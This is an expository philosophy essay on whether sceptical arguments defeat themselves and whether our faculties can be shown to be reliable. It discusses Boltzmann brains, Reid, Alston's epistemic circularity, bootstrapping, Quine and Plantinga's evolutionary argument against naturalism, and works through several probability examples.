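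A sceptic could try to escape this problem by holding the whole argument in mind at once, so that he never relies on memory. Rinard admits that philosophers disagree about how much a person can think in a single moment, and that she takes sides on this and several other disputed questions. The four premises about the external world might fit into one moment, but the further steps to scepticism about the past, and then about complex reasoning, are much less likely to fit.

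Satta (2023), in *Reasoning One's Way Back into Skepticism*, offers the sceptic other replies. He can deny that we *know* about the external world without denying that our beliefs about it are justified. He may then still be justified in trusting his memory, and so in trusting a long argument. This works, but it makes his scepticism milder, because he can no longer object when people say they have good reason to believe that they have hands. He can also care more about having true beliefs than about being rational. Scepticism might be true even if it is irrational to believe it, so Rinard has not shown that such a sceptic is mistaken, but he can no longer offer the rest of us a reason to agree with him. Finally, he can treat suspending judgement as the default. Rinard would answer that suspending judgement is irrational for the same sorts of reason as belief, so this reply depends on whether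 she is right.

Rinard does not claim to have found the sceptic's false premise, and in this respect she compares herself with G. E. Moore, the Cambridge philosopher who rejected scepticism because it conflicts with common sense. But she thinks Moore's approach fails, because philosophical arguments can sometimes overturn common sense. On her view we can't simply ignore the sceptic, because our right to our most basic beliefs depends on the success of some argument like hers. We have to follow his reasoning a long way to discover that it defeats itself.

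### Imploding the demon

Wright (1991) had earlier argued, in *Scepticism and Dreaming: Imploding the Demon*, that a certain kind of sceptical argument defeats itself. O'Hara describes this kind of argument in *Sceptical Overkill*. The sceptic supposes that there is a state which disables our faculties and which nobody can detect from inside, such as deception by Descartes's malicious demon. A person in this state can't tell whether her experiences come from the things around her. If such a state is possible, the sceptic argues, nobody can be fully confident of not being in it.

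The sceptic's argument about dreams might defeat itself, because people could reason badly while seeming to themselves to reason well, just as they could dream without being able to tell. If the mere possibility of an undetectable dream means that we can't rely on our senses, the mere possibility of undetectable bad reasoning should mean that we can't rely on our reasoning. But then nobody can rely on the sceptic's argument. The sceptic has to explain why only the first possibility matters.

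In *The Exorcist's Nightmare*, Tymoczko and Vogel interpret Wright as trying to show that the argument about dreaming is unsound, meaning that it has a false premise or a faulty step. Self-defeat alone couldn't show this, because it would remove our justification for the premises without making any of them false.

O'Hara objects that the sceptic's doubt undermines Wright's argument too. If nobody can be confident of being free from an undetectable disability, a reader following Wright's argument can't be either. Wright could reply that he is only assuming the sceptic's principle for the sake of argument, as the traveller did with the timetable. This is fair if he only wants to show that the sceptic's argument defeats itself. If he also wants us to trust our senses again, he needs a reason that doesn't come from the sceptic's principle.

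Rinard objects instead that Wright sets up the sceptic's argument in an unusual way, and that his criticisms don't apply to a more common version. Her own four premises, for example, are about neutral evidence, not disabled faculties.

Wright later defended other answers. In *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)* (2014), he argues that some beliefs can have a warrant that doesn't come from evidence. In *So, Was Moore Basically Right?* (2025), he disagrees with Adam Leite, who holds that our ordinary outlook is enough to neutralise scepticism about the external world, without any theory of knowledge.

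### When a faculty reports that it is unreliable

The quick dismissal also fails for a simpler reason, which an example with invented numbers illustrates. A faculty produces a report that it is unreliable. Before the report, you thought there was a 10% chance that the faculty was unreliable. A reliable faculty would mistakenly produce such a report 2% of the time, and an unreliable one would produce it 50% of the time.

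Imagine 1,000 faculties like this one. About 100 of them are unreliable, and 50 of those produce a report that they are unreliable. Of the other 900, which are reliable, 18 produce the same report. So if your faculty produces this report, the chance that it is unreliable rises from 10% to about 74% (50 out of 68). Ignoring the report because it came from a doubtful source would be a serious mistake.

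Now suppose that an unreliable faculty would give this report only 1% of the time, perhaps because it usually produces gibberish. Then only 1 of the 100 unreliable faculties gives the report, while 18 of the 900 reliable ones still do. The chance that yours is unreliable falls to 1 in 19, or about 5%, so you should trust it more after it reports that it doesn't work. If both kinds of faculty gave the report equally often, the chance would stay at 10%.

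As with Elga's pill bottle, you don't swing back and forth between trust and distrust, because the calculation already allows for bad sources. Your trust in the faculty also doesn't fall to zero, as Hume's picture of the queen and the patent would suggest.

But the calculation relies on something other than the faculty in doubt. You need the figures of 10%, 2% and 50%, and the ability to work out what follows from them. If your eyesight is in doubt, an optician can read you the figures from her records. If your memory is in doubt, a friend can keep the records for you. If your reasoning is in doubt, the problem is harder, because people who reason badly may get 74% when the right answer is 5%. You might try to allow for this by giving half your trust to the calculation and half to your original 10%, which comes to about 42%, but you would be relying on your reasoning to work that out too.

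If a doubt is local, we can often calculate how far to trust a faculty that gives us evidence of its own unreliability. If the doubt is global, we can't, because every faculty we would use to get the figures or do the calculation is also in doubt. Neither the sceptic nor we can then calculate whether our faculties are probably good or bad.

### Are we random fluctuations?

A test case from physics is the Boltzmann brain, a conscious lump of matter that random fluctuations assemble complete with false memories. Carroll (2013), in *The Higgs Boson vs. Boltzmann Brains*, explains why the standard model of cosmology, which fits current observations very well, may predict such brains. If the universe keeps expanding and settles for ever into an almost empty state, the empty space will still have a small temperature and so will fluctuate at random. Over endless time even very improbable fluctuations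 will happen, including ones that produce intelligent observers and copies of any region of the present universe. Carroll and his co-author Kimberly Boddy find this unacceptable and consider whether the Higgs field could prevent it by making empty space unstable, so that it decays. To solve the problem without relying on a disputed way of counting observers, the decay would have to happen on a timescale comparable to the current age of the universe.

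The argument that you are probably a Boltzmann brain has two steps, which Elga takes from the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci. First, ordinary scientific evidence makes it reasonable to take seriously the possibility that most observers in the universe with exactly your evidence are Boltzmann brains. Second, under a principle of indifference, you should consider yourself equally likely to be any of the observers with that evidence.

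Carroll calls the resulting position "cognitively unstable" and refers to similar cases that the philosopher David Albert discussed in *Time and Chance* (2000). If you decide that you aren't a Boltzmann brain, you can trust your memories of astronomy, so the cosmology is well supported. But the cosmology and the principle of indifference together imply that you probably are a Boltzmann brain. If you accept that, you must think that your memories are random, and you lose your reason for believing in the cosmology. Carroll concludes that such a theory cannot be both true and justifiably believed.

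The blog post *Boltzmann Brains, Evil Demons, and Why It's Occasionally a Good Idea* (2017) presents Carroll as concluding that the only way out is to live in a universe that will never contain Boltzmann brains, for example because it won't last long enough in its present form. Instability can't establish this claim about the universe itself, because a theory may be true even if nobody could justifiably believe it.

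Elga thinks there is no instability. If you reject the principle of indifference and remain almost certain that you are human, however large the universe is, you can accept the cosmology and go on trusting your memories. If you accept the principle, you should think it very unlikely that you are a human in a large universe, but you may still be a human in a universe too small to contain any Boltzmann brains. To decide between this and being a Boltzmann brain in a large universe, you have to compare how likely each would make your current experience.

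A human in a small universe would be unlikely to find evidence that the universe is large. But Don Page, and Dogramaci with Miriam Schoenfield, have pointed out that Boltzmann brains would probably have a much wider range of experiences than humans do, so any particular human-like experience would be extremely rare among them. Suppose you start by thinking the two possibilities equally likely, and that the chance of your exact experience is 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> if you are a human in a small universe and 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> if you are a Boltzmann brain (these numbers are invented). You should then think it ten billion times more likely that you are the human. The same reasoning applies in the example where an unreliable faculty rarely indicates that it is unreliable.

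On these assumptions, your reason to reject the cosmology is that it makes your experience so improbable, not that believing it would be unstable. This is still an odd reason, because it means a person could learn that the universe will not last for ever just by noticing that her experience is orderly, even if every telescope observation supported the opposite conclusion.

The result also depends on how we count observers. Elga's calculation treats you roughly as a random sample from all observers, a rule he acknowledges philosophers dispute. Others would favour a theory in proportion to the number of observers who have exactly your experience. A large enough universe contains a vast number of such observers, however rare they are among its Boltzmann brains, so this second rule would favour the cosmology that Elga's calculation counts against.

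Elga then considers the case most favourable to the charge of instability, in which the evidence for a large universe is so strong that a human in a small one would almost never have it. Other strange possibilities then become serious competitors, such as that everyone you have met is an actor in a conspiracy, that you are insane, or that alien scientists keep your brain in a vat. You should conclude that something is badly wrong, but you shouldn't be confident that you are a Boltzmann brain. You would become confident of that only if it made your experience vastly more likely than any of its rivals did, which Elga finds implausible. Even then, he says, your position would be as stable as that of the woman with the pill bottle, because your reason for believing it wouldn't depend on your being an ordinary human.

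That last claim is harder to accept than the rest. Elga assumes from the start that you are rational. But if random fluctuations assembled your brain a moment ago, they could just as well have given you the feeling of having compared probabilities when you hadn't. Becoming confident that you are a Boltzmann brain would therefore cast doubt on your reasoning as well as your memories, and you would have no other faculty to check the calculation with. Elga's model shows what an ideally rational person with certain starting probabilities should believe, but it doesn't show that you are such a person.

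We could also resist the argument before doing any calculation. Some philosophers doubt that a randomly formed lump of matter could be conscious, perhaps because consciousness requires an evolutionary past. Others hold that our evidence includes our actual dealings with phones and tables, which no Boltzmann brain has had. Elga leaves both replies open, but notes that they may face problems with larger and longer-lived fluctuations, miniature universes that Bradford Saad calls "Boltzmann bubbles".

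A cosmologist has a more modest option, which doesn't require her to decide who she is. The standard model fits the observed parts of the universe well, but physicists don't expect it to be the final theory, and its forecast of an endless, empty future lies far outside anything they have tested. She can treat the prediction of Boltzmann brains as a sign that the model is incomplete about the far future, look for something like the decay that Boddy and Carroll proposed, and go on using the model to explain the galaxies she observes. But if the theory that replaces it also predicts Boltzmann brains, she will have to decide how to count observers after all.

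## Can we use our faculties to show that they are reliable?

A person who calculates how far to trust a doubtful faculty has to use another faculty, and sooner or later she has to rely on one she hasn't tested. Reid thought we should admit this at the start. In the sixth of his *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man*, he lists twelve first principles about matters that could have been otherwise. The seventh, as Rysiew quotes it, is that "the natural faculties, by which we distinguish truth from error, are not fallacious".

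Reid's seventh principle is about our faculties themselves, and it covers all of them. Some of his other principles look like parts of it, such as his claims that the things we distinctly remember really happened and that the things we distinctly perceive really exist. But Rysiew argues that the principles before the seventh contain nothing about knowledge. Someone can be sure that it rained yesterday without having any opinion about memory.

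Thomas Reid doesn't think anyone can prove that our faculties are reliable. Descartes had tried, by arguing that God gave us our faculties and would not deceive us. Reid replies that if our faculties were fallacious, they could have misled Descartes in this argument too. *Thomas Reid on Epistemic Principles* (Alston 1985) quotes Reid as saying that we must accept our faculties' own testimony that they are truthful "until God gives us new faculties to sit in judgment upon the old". Reid also compares the attempt to asking a man whether he is honest (*Epistemic Circularity*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). An honest man and a liar would both say yes, so we would learn nothing from the answer. We might learn something by cross-examining him, since a liar may contradict himself.

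### Reasons without a proof

Reid thinks that nobody can prove a first principle directly, but he allows that other considerations can support one. He gives great weight to what people of every age and nation agree on, and thinks that features common to all languages often reveal such agreement. He also looks for opinions that children hold before anyone could have taught them, and for opinions that people need to conduct their lives. Reid says that if nearly everyone were wrong about something so plain, the error would have to have an equally general cause.

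Alston points out that we rely on our senses to discover all this. We learn what other nations believe by watching them or reading about them, and we learn that people can't live without trusting their eyes by seeing what happens when they try. If Reid meant these facts to prove that perception is reliable, his proof would have the same fault as Descartes's. Alston thinks that on the whole Reid didn't, and finds a better argument in his work. Even if our faculties were perfect, we couldn't prove them reliable without relying on them, so our lack of a proof is no reason to suspect them. Similarly, failing an exam is no sign of laziness if the exam is in a language that no student knows.

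This removes one ground for suspicion, but it gives us no positive reason to trust our faculties, since the lazy students fail too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid*, Reid believed he didn't need such a reason. He thought he could answer a hypothesis such as Descartes's deceiving demon by showing that it is no more likely than our ordinary belief in the world around us. But if the two were equally likely, we should suspend judgement between them. So Reid's answer works only if ordinary beliefs deserve some trust before anyone has compared them with the alternatives.

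### A record of success

The most obvious way to support a faculty is to point to its record. Bondy imagines reading Descartes for the first time, wondering whether his eyesight is reliable, and looking round his apartment. He might then argue as follows:

1. I formed the belief that there are books on the shelf, and there are.
2. I formed the belief that there is a sofa beside me, and there is.
3. I formed many other beliefs of this kind, and they were true too.
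4. So my eyesight is reliable.

All the premises may be true, and generalising from a large and varied sample is usually a good way to reason. The argument also isn't logically circular, because the conclusion is not one of the premises. But he only knows that the books are on the shelf because he sees them there. He is relying on a faculty to show that the same faculty is reliable, a fault that Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, calls epistemic circularity.

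It is hard to show that perception is reliable without relying on perception. Suppose you believe that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. You can check by looking, or by examining a photograph. You could have one instrument read the photograph and another record the result, but eventually somebody has to look at an instrument. Alston imagines ecologists who can calculate where a goldfinch must be, as astronomers calculated the position of Neptune. They would still need observations to develop their theory and to tell them where to start the calculation. The argument that perception must be reliable because it helps us predict events so well also relies on perception, since we find out whether our predictions came true by looking. Alston thinks it very likely that every argument for the reliability of perception is circular, though he doesn't claim to have shown this.

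Bondy nevertheless holds that a track-record argument can justify its conclusion. He assumes that we are justified in believing what looks to us to be so, unless we have sufficient reason to think otherwise. We don't first have to be justified in believing that our eyesight is reliable. He can then be justified in believing each premise, and can infer the conclusion from them. This resembles the externalist readings of Hume, on which custom can justify beliefs before anyone has defended custom.

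Some philosophers say that seeing a sofa can justify a belief only if one also has a justified belief that eyesight is reliable. Alston thinks this demand would go on for ever. If seeing the sofa isn't enough, then perhaps seeing it and justifiably trusting one's eyes isn't enough either, unless one also has a justified belief that people who do both are usually right. Alston asks why, if we may refuse the demand at some stage, we shouldn't refuse it at the first.

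Yet a track-record argument can't persuade anyone who doubts perception in practice as well as in words. Such a person doubts the premise about the sofa as much as the conclusion. According to Alston, the argument can still help someone who relies on his eyes all day, as Descartes did, but wonders whether he has any reason to. It can lead him to believe explicitly what he had taken for granted.

Even this person will fail if he insists on justifying everything he uses. To defend his belief about the sofa, he has to cite the principle that seeing something justifies believing it. Alston thinks that anyone who asserts this principle is asserting, among other things, that the senses are reliable. The man has therefore used the claim he set out to justify as a premise, which makes his argument logically circular.

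### A hundred readings and a dipstick

Alston later admitted that his defence of track-record arguments doesn't help us decide which methods to trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark that we could say the same of crystal-ball gazing. If crystal-ball gazing is reliable, we can use its track record to show that it is.

In 2000 Jonathan Vogel turned this complaint into an objection to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it. In his example, a driver called Roxanne has an accurate fuel gauge. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, specifies that she has no justification for believing either that the gauge is reliable or that it isn't. When the gauge reads "full", she believes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge read "full" when the tank was full. She does the same with every other reading for weeks. Eventually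 she concludes that the gauge is reliable, because it has been right every time.

Roxanne's eyesight, the gauge, and generalising from many cases are all reliable, so according to reliabilism she has learned that her gauge works. Vogel calls her procedure bootstrapping and thinks it obvious that nobody can learn anything about a gauge this way, so he concludes that reliabilism is wrong.

Comparing two hypotheses, that the gauge is good and that it is bad, shows what is wrong with her procedure. Suppose that a good gauge is right 95% of the time and a bad one half the time. Roxanne compares each of a hundred readings with her belief about the tank, which she got from that same reading. She would find a hundred agreements whether the gauge was good or bad. Since her result is equally probable on both hypotheses, it favours neither, and she should be no more confident in the gauge than she was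 at the start.

Now suppose she checks the tank with an accurate dipstick ten times and it agrees with the gauge each time. If the gauge's errors are independent, the probability of ten agreements is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6, for a good gauge, and 0.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.001, for a bad one. The ten checks therefore favour the good gauge by about 600 to 1, whereas a hundred readings without a dipstick did not favour it at all. Even if she initially thought the gauge had only a 1% chance of being good, she should now think the chance is about 86%.

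The dipstick is an independent check, a test of one source by another that doesn't fail for the same reasons. If the mechanic had marked the dipstick by copying the gauge, ten agreements would be no better evidence than Roxanne's hundred. Her method could never have counted against the gauge. Titelbaum discusses the case under the apt heading "no-lose epistemology".

Stewart Cohen argues that the difficulty also arises for any other theory on which people can know things through a source before they know that the source is reliable. In one of his examples, someone sees a table that looks red, concludes that it is red, and infers from this that it isn't a white table with red lights shining on it. The factory visitor who sees red-looking widgets could likewise rule out red lamps without looking up at the ceiling, which seems much too easy.

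*Proper bootstrapping* (2013) defends reliabilism by arguing that fairly modest restrictions on this kind of reasoning block the objection. The dipstick example suggests one such restriction, that a test supports a source only if the source could have failed it. A reliabilist can accept this and still say that Roxanne knows how much fuel she has, though she can't use that knowledge to show that the gauge is reliable.

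This restriction also counts against Bondy's argument about his eyesight. If he formed the belief that there was a sofa beside him and counted it as true because of the same look, he did just what Roxanne did. Sitting down on the sofa would have tested the belief, because he could have fallen if he was wrong. A track-record argument that involves no such test doesn't give even a person without doubts any additional reason to trust his eyes, which is a worse fault than failing to persuade doubters.

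### Harmful and harmless circles

We might try to avoid all this by requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they can know anything through it, but this requirement implies that nobody knows anything. To find out whether a source is reliable, we need to know some truths to compare it with. If these come from the same source, we are using it before we know that it is reliable. If they come from another source, we first need to know that this one is reliable, and so on until we run out of sources. Philosophers call this ancient difficulty the problem of the criterion.

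Reid's seventh principle offers a way out, because he thinks we know directly, through common sense and without inference, that our faculties are reliable. But if we may trust common sense only when we know that it is reliable, we must also rely on common sense to know that. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to trusting a guru. It would be foolish to call him reliable because his statements are true if our only reason for thinking them true is that he made them, and even more foolish to call him reliable because he says he is.

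Michael Bergmann defends Reid by distinguishing harmful from harmless circularity. The circularity is harmful if you have begun to doubt your colour vision. Your doubt is an undercutting defeater for everything you believe about colours, and you can't remove it by looking at some tomatoes and noting that they look red and are red. But someone who has no such doubt, and no reason for one, hasn't lost her justification for believing that the tomatoes are red. Bergmann thinks she may use this belief, and others like it, to learn that her colour vision is reliable.

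This explains well why a circular argument can't remove a doubt. It doesn't explain what is wrong with Roxanne's reasoning, because she never doubted her gauge. She didn't know whether it was accurate, and she had no more evidence of that after her hundred readings than before. Bergmann could say that drivers ought to doubt gauges they haven't checked, since everyone knows gauges break. But then he would have to explain why we needn't doubt an unchecked faculty, when everyone knows that eyes and memories fail too.

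Ernest Sosa accepts that circularity is unavoidable but argues that it can still have value. He distinguishes animal knowledge, which requires only a true belief from a reliable source, from reflective knowledge, which also requires a coherent view of one's sources and of why they are reliable. A child who sees a dog has animal knowledge that there is a dog. She gains reflective knowledge once she has also learned something about eyes and light that fits with what she sees.

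Cohen and James Van Cleve object that Roxanne could reach reflective knowledge by the same steps as before. She starts with animal knowledge of her tank, infers that the gauge is reliable, and then has a coherent view of the gauge and the tank. A crystal-gazer could develop an equally coherent view, in which the ball reveals the future, has an excellent record, and shows how its powers work. Sosa can answer that the gazer knows nothing, because the ball is in fact unreliable, so he had no animal knowledge to begin with. That is true, but the gazer would say the same about people who trust their eyes. Bergmann and Sosa explain how we can have knowledge if our faculties are good, but they don't give us a way to find out whether our faculties are good.

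Most crystal-gazers can check the ball's predictions with their own eyes, however. If the ball shows rain on Tuesday, they can look out of the window on Tuesday and may find that the ball was wrong. They can rule out every possible failure only by using the ball itself to find out whether it rained. We don't usually test our faculties this way. We touch what we think we see, compare our memories with diaries, and ask other people what they heard, and any of these checks could expose a mistake.

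Such comparisons could reveal that a faculty is unreliable. Alvin Goldman suggests that if our eyes went wrong at random, they would give us a mass of inconsistent beliefs, and we would stop trusting them. Alston makes a similar point on Reid's behalf. We might have remembered discovering that memory is unreliable, or found that what people see has no regular connection with what is in front of them. Instead, he says, our faculties have proved to be "self-confirming, rather than self-refuting". He doesn't regard this as a proof, but it is better evidence than Roxanne's, because the result could have been different.

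Agreement among our faculties is evidence that they don't fail at random, just as a dipstick reading that matches a fuel gauge is evidence that the gauge isn't right only half the time. But it isn't evidence against faculties that all fail consistently. A brain in a vat would feel a solid table wherever it seemed to see one, and would seem to remember that the table was there yesterday. Comparing our faculties with each other also doesn't help against a doubt about all of them at once.

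### Does physics discredit the senses?

Scientists have compared the senses with each other, and with instruments, far more thoroughly than anyone else. In *An Inquiry into Meaning and Truth* (1940), Bertrand Russell argued that the results damage the view we start from, which he calls naive realism. This is the doctrine that things are as they seem, so that grass is green, stones are hard and snow is cold. According to physics, Russell says, the greenness, hardness and coldness of these things are very different from anything in our experience, and a person who seems to observe a stone is really observing its effects on himself. Yet physicists reached these results by starting from ordinary observation. Russell concludes that "naive realism, if true, is false", and is therefore false.

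We can set out his argument in four lines:

1. If naive realism is true, physics is true.
2. If physics is true, naive realism is false.
3. So if naive realism is true, it is false.
4. So naive realism is false.

If both premises are true, naive realism is self-refuting, but the first premise is doubtful. Physicists started from ordinary observation, but they also needed many experiments and much mathematics to reach their theories. A naive realist could accept all their observations and still think that they made a mistake in the theory. Physics gives us strong reason to reject naive realism, but we can't derive that reason from naive realism alone, because it depends on the evidence for physics.

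Physics would undermine itself if it depended on naive realism, but physicists need much less than that. When someone reads a voltmeter, she relies on seeing that the needle is nearer to 7 than to 8. It doesn't matter whether the needle's blackness is anything like the way it looks to her. Physicists would be in serious trouble if physics implied that people can't see where needles are, but it doesn't. Optics helps to explain how people see a needle's position, and why they should read the dial from directly in front.

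Russell also goes too far when he says that we observe only effects on ourselves. Physics implies that we see a stone by means of light that reaches our eyes, but it doesn't follow that we see the light or our eyes instead of the stone. Similarly, we hear a friend over the telephone even though we do so by means of electrical signals.

### May we answer the sceptic with science?

W. V. Quine took a more favourable view of what science can do. In *The Nature of Natural Knowledge* (1975) he wrote that "sceptical doubts are scientific doubts". We call it an illusion that a stick looks bent in water only because we already know about sticks and water. More elaborate doubts rely on more elaborate knowledge, such as the fact that our only information about distant things comes from light striking a small surface at the back of the eye. Quine thinks that if the sceptic may use such facts to raise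 a doubt, we may use the rest of science to answer it. We can investigate how people get from these slight stimulations to a theory of the world, and why the theory predicts events so well. Quine was not worried about circularity, because he had given up hope of deducing science from something more certain.

Barry Stroud replied, most fully in *The Significance of Philosophical Scepticism* (1984), that the sceptic can argue from science without believing it, as the traveller did with the station's timetable. If science isn't true, it gives us no knowledge of the world. If it is true, our senses receive very little information, and a quite different world could have produced the same stimulations. So even then, the sceptic says, we can't tell which world we live in. Either way, we don't know that science is true.

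Quine had already granted that the sceptic may assume science in order to refute it, but he thought the sceptic hadn't succeeded. Science shows that people sometimes suffer illusions, and Quine considered it an overreaction to reject all of science for that reason. In *Things and Their Place in Theories* (1981) he allowed that experience might one day justify the sceptic, for example if our predictions began to fail badly while predictions based on dreams began to succeed. Until something like that happened, he saw no reason to give up science.

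Stroud's sceptic may use science in his argument, but he then has to show that science fails by its own standards, and the argument from slight stimulations doesn't show this. Other worlds could have produced the same stimulations, but this matters only if knowledge requires us to rule out every alternative. Scientists don't require that. A chemist who weighs a sample three times on two different balances will report its weight, even though faulty balances could have given her the same figures. If the sceptic insists on a stricter standard, that standard is his own, and Quine's scientists may ask why they should adopt it.

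Stroud has another objection that Quine's answer doesn't meet. A psychologist who studies how other people judge distances can measure the distances herself and see how often those people are right. I can't make the same comparison when I ask whether my own beliefs about the world are right in general, because any measurement I make would only give me more beliefs of the same kind. Quine would say that there is no position outside science from which to ask this question, and that we shouldn't expect an answer. But a scientific account of perception can't answer it for someone who does ask, since he would have to trust perception to accept the account.

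People who already give their faculties some trust can use Quine's science to find out where that trust is misplaced. For example, pilots flying through cloud can feel certain that they are level while the aircraft is banking. Physiologists have traced this to the way the inner ear responds to a long, steady turn, and pilots learn to rely instead on their instruments, which they still need their eyes to read.

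## Do evolution and psychology discredit the minds that discovered them?

Pilots can stop trusting their sense of balance because they have instruments to trust instead. Some theories seem to discredit our faculties without leaving us anything else to trust, and Charles Darwin feared that his own theory might be one of them. In 1881 he wrote to William Graham that he had a "horrid doubt" about whether we can trust the convictions of a mind that developed from the minds of lower animals. He asked whether anyone would trust a monkey's convictions, if monkeys have any.

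### From Darwin's doubt to Plantinga's argument

Alvin Plantinga (2000), in *An Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, quotes Darwin's letter and turns the doubt against people who believe in evolution but not in God. He uses three letters:

- R is the claim that our faculties are reliable, meaning that most of the beliefs they produce are true.
- N is naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God.
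- E is the claim that our faculties arose through the processes that evolutionary biologists describe.

P(R | N and E) is the probability that our faculties are reliable if N and E are both true. Plantinga claims that this probability is low or "inscrutable", meaning that nobody can tell what it is.

His reason is that natural selection depends on what animals do. An animal that avoids tigers tends to leave more offspring than one that doesn't, whatever either of them believes. Plantinga goes through the possible relations between belief and behaviour in his lecture outline of the same title. Beliefs might not affect behaviour at all, or they might affect it only through their electrical and chemical properties, as a book can hold a door open whatever is written in it. In either case, he argues, whether a belief is true makes no difference to survival, so we have no reason to expect most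 beliefs to be true.

Even if the content of our beliefs guides what we do, Plantinga thinks false beliefs could guide us just as well. He imagines Paul, a prehistoric hominid who runs away from a tiger. Paul may run because he wants to live. But he would also run if he wanted to pet the tiger and believed the best way to pet it was to run away from it.

The rest of the argument goes as follows:

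1. P(R | N and E) is low or inscrutable.
2. Someone who believes N and E, and sees that (1) is true, has a reason to stop believing R.
3. All her beliefs come from her faculties, so she also has a reason to stop trusting each of them.
4. N and E are among those beliefs, so she has a reason to stop believing them too.

Plantinga supports the second step with an analogy. An explorer on a distant planet finds something like a radio, which produces English sentences about things she can't check, such as the current weather in Beijing. At first she believes them. Then she realises that she has no idea what the device is for or how it came to exist. Unless she learns more about it, she should stop believing what she hears. He thinks a person who accepts N and E is in the same position with her own mind.

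This doubt is global. Plantinga concludes that it is irrational to accept N and E together, not that either is false. He recommends giving up N and keeping some form of E, because someone who believes that God guided evolution can expect God to have given people what they need for knowledge. Of the four claims that cannot all be true, he rejects the claim that someone has good reason to believe N and E together. Most of his critics instead reject the claim that N and E are good reason to distrust our faculties.

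### Would false beliefs have kept Paul alive?

W. V. Quine found Darwin's theory encouraging because creatures who are always wrong in their inductions have a "pathetic but praiseworthy tendency" to die before reproducing. Paul's belief that the best way to pet an animal is to run away from it saves him from one tiger, but it would also make him run away from his dog. Besides, Paul inherits eyes and a brain that form new beliefs every hour, rather than the beliefs themselves. It is hard to see how these could produce a useful mistake for each new situation without keeping track of what the situation is.

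Plantinga has a better example for this purpose, a tribe who think that everything is a witch. They believe that this witch is good to eat and that one is dangerous. Nearly all their beliefs are false, but they survive because they attribute the right properties to the right things. But these people can tell food from predators. Apart from one recurring mistake, their faculties work well, and they could use them to study animals or fossils. Plantinga replies in a note that we could invent stranger systems of belief, which would produce the same behaviour without being even loosely accurate.

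Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, object that natural selection acts only on variants that actually occur. Machine guns would help zebras against lions, but no zebra was ever born with one. Similarly, a philosopher can describe a system of useful false beliefs without giving us any reason to think that some of our ancestors had it, and the objection is stronger against more far-fetched systems.

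Fitelson and Sober also discuss the possibility that beliefs don't cause behaviour. In some populations, the same gene causes both resistance to malaria and anaemia, so the two go together although neither causes the other. True beliefs and useful behaviour might also go together if the same events in the brain produced both. Law (2012), in *Naturalism, Evolution and True Belief*, argues for a closer connection, a conceptual link between what someone believes and how he behaves. For example, it would be strange to say that a thirsty man believes there is water in the jug if he never reaches for it. Law argues that such links would allow natural selection to favour true beliefs even if their content had no effect on behaviour.

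Even if selection acts only on behaviour, true beliefs are more likely to evolve than false ones if they lead to useful behaviour more often. Fitelson and Sober compare denying this to a mistake about barometers. A low barometer reading is evidence that it will rain tomorrow, but once we know that a storm is approaching, the reading adds no further evidence. In the same way, once we know how useful a piece of behaviour is, it makes no further difference whether the belief behind it is true. Cognitive scientists rely on the link between accuracy and useful behaviour when they explain why we see some regions of space as empty and others as filled. Korman, in *Debunking Arguments in Metaethics and Metaphysics*, observes that such an explanation is bound to include the fact that an animal has to track its surroundings accurately to move around in them.

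The first step of Plantinga's argument therefore looks false for beliefs about tigers and tables, but the case of theories is less clear. Fitelson and Sober suggest replacing R with separate claims about how reliable we are on each subject. Evolution would lead us to expect people to be reliable on practical matters and less so in philosophy, theology and theoretical science. Plantinga mentions Evan Fales's suggestion that Darwin's own doubt covered only religious, philosophical and theoretical beliefs.

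This doubt is local, but it may still threaten N and E, because they are theoretical claims rather than beliefs about everyday dangers such as tigers. Evolution has a good defence, because biologists can check their theories against what they see and count, and don't have to trust a special talent for theorising. Darwin bred pigeons and measured skeletons, and other people could repeat his measurements. Fitelson and Sober add that the same rule of logic may help someone both to avoid tigers and to do quantum physics. They think biologists should take the doubt as a reason for humility, since it helps explain why people make mistakes in theoretical matters. Measurements give less support to naturalism, but the same is true of the belief that God guided evolution.

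### Can an improbable thing still have happened?

Suppose that P(R | N and E) is low after all. The probability of drawing the seven of diamonds from an ordinary pack of cards is 1 in 52, but Fitelson and Sober point out that someone who draws it need not conclude that the pack was rigged. If she has other evidence that the pack was ordinary, she should accept that something improbable happened. Similarly, people who believe N and E may think that evolution was unlikely to produce reliable faculties and still believe that it did, if they have some other reason to believe R.

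Fitelson and Sober first made this point against what Plantinga called his preliminary argument, in which he used R as evidence that N and E are probably false. They also found an arithmetical mistake in it. Plantinga had treated R as almost certain, P(R | N and E) as low, and the combination of N and E as about as probable beforehand as traditional theism, its only serious rival. But if each rival starts with a probability of 0.5, and R has a probability of 0.2 given N and E and at most 1 given theism, then the overall probability of R is at most 0.6. In *Probability and defeaters* (2003), Plantinga admitted that he had confused the probability of R by itself with its probability given everything else we know. He said that this error did not affect his main argument, which assumes that the believer in N and E has no other information about R.

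Fitelson and Sober complained that Plantinga had never defended this assumption. He defends it in his 2000 statement by asking where an evolutionary naturalist could get other information about whether her faculties are reliable. She would have to get it from those same faculties, which are already in doubt. He cites Reid's remark that we can't settle whether a man is honest by asking him, and says the same problem affects any attempt to test our faculties scientifically.

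Plantinga defends this further in *It's No Illusion!*, a reply to the philosopher William Talbott. Suppose I discover that I have taken a drug called XX, which ruins all the faculties of 95% of the people who take it. The other 5% have a gene that protects them. I then seem to receive a telephone call from my doctor, who tells me I have the gene. Plantinga thinks I still shouldn't trust my faculties, because I might be imagining the call. Talbott answers that if my experiences and memories all fit together, I have evidence that I escaped. Plantinga replies that if someone else, Sam, had taken XX and everything seemed coherent to him, the probability that Sam's faculties were reliable would still be about 5%.

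That depends on how often people with ruined faculties find their experience coherent. Suppose 100 people take the drug and 5 are unharmed. If the other 95 all find their experience coherent too, Sam's chance of being unharmed stays at 5%. If only 1% of them do, then on average about one harmed person finds their experience coherent along with the 5 unharmed people, and Sam's chance rises to about 84%. But Sam would have to rely on his memory to know that his experience has been coherent, so Plantinga is right that a person with good reason for such a doubt couldn't get rid of it this way.

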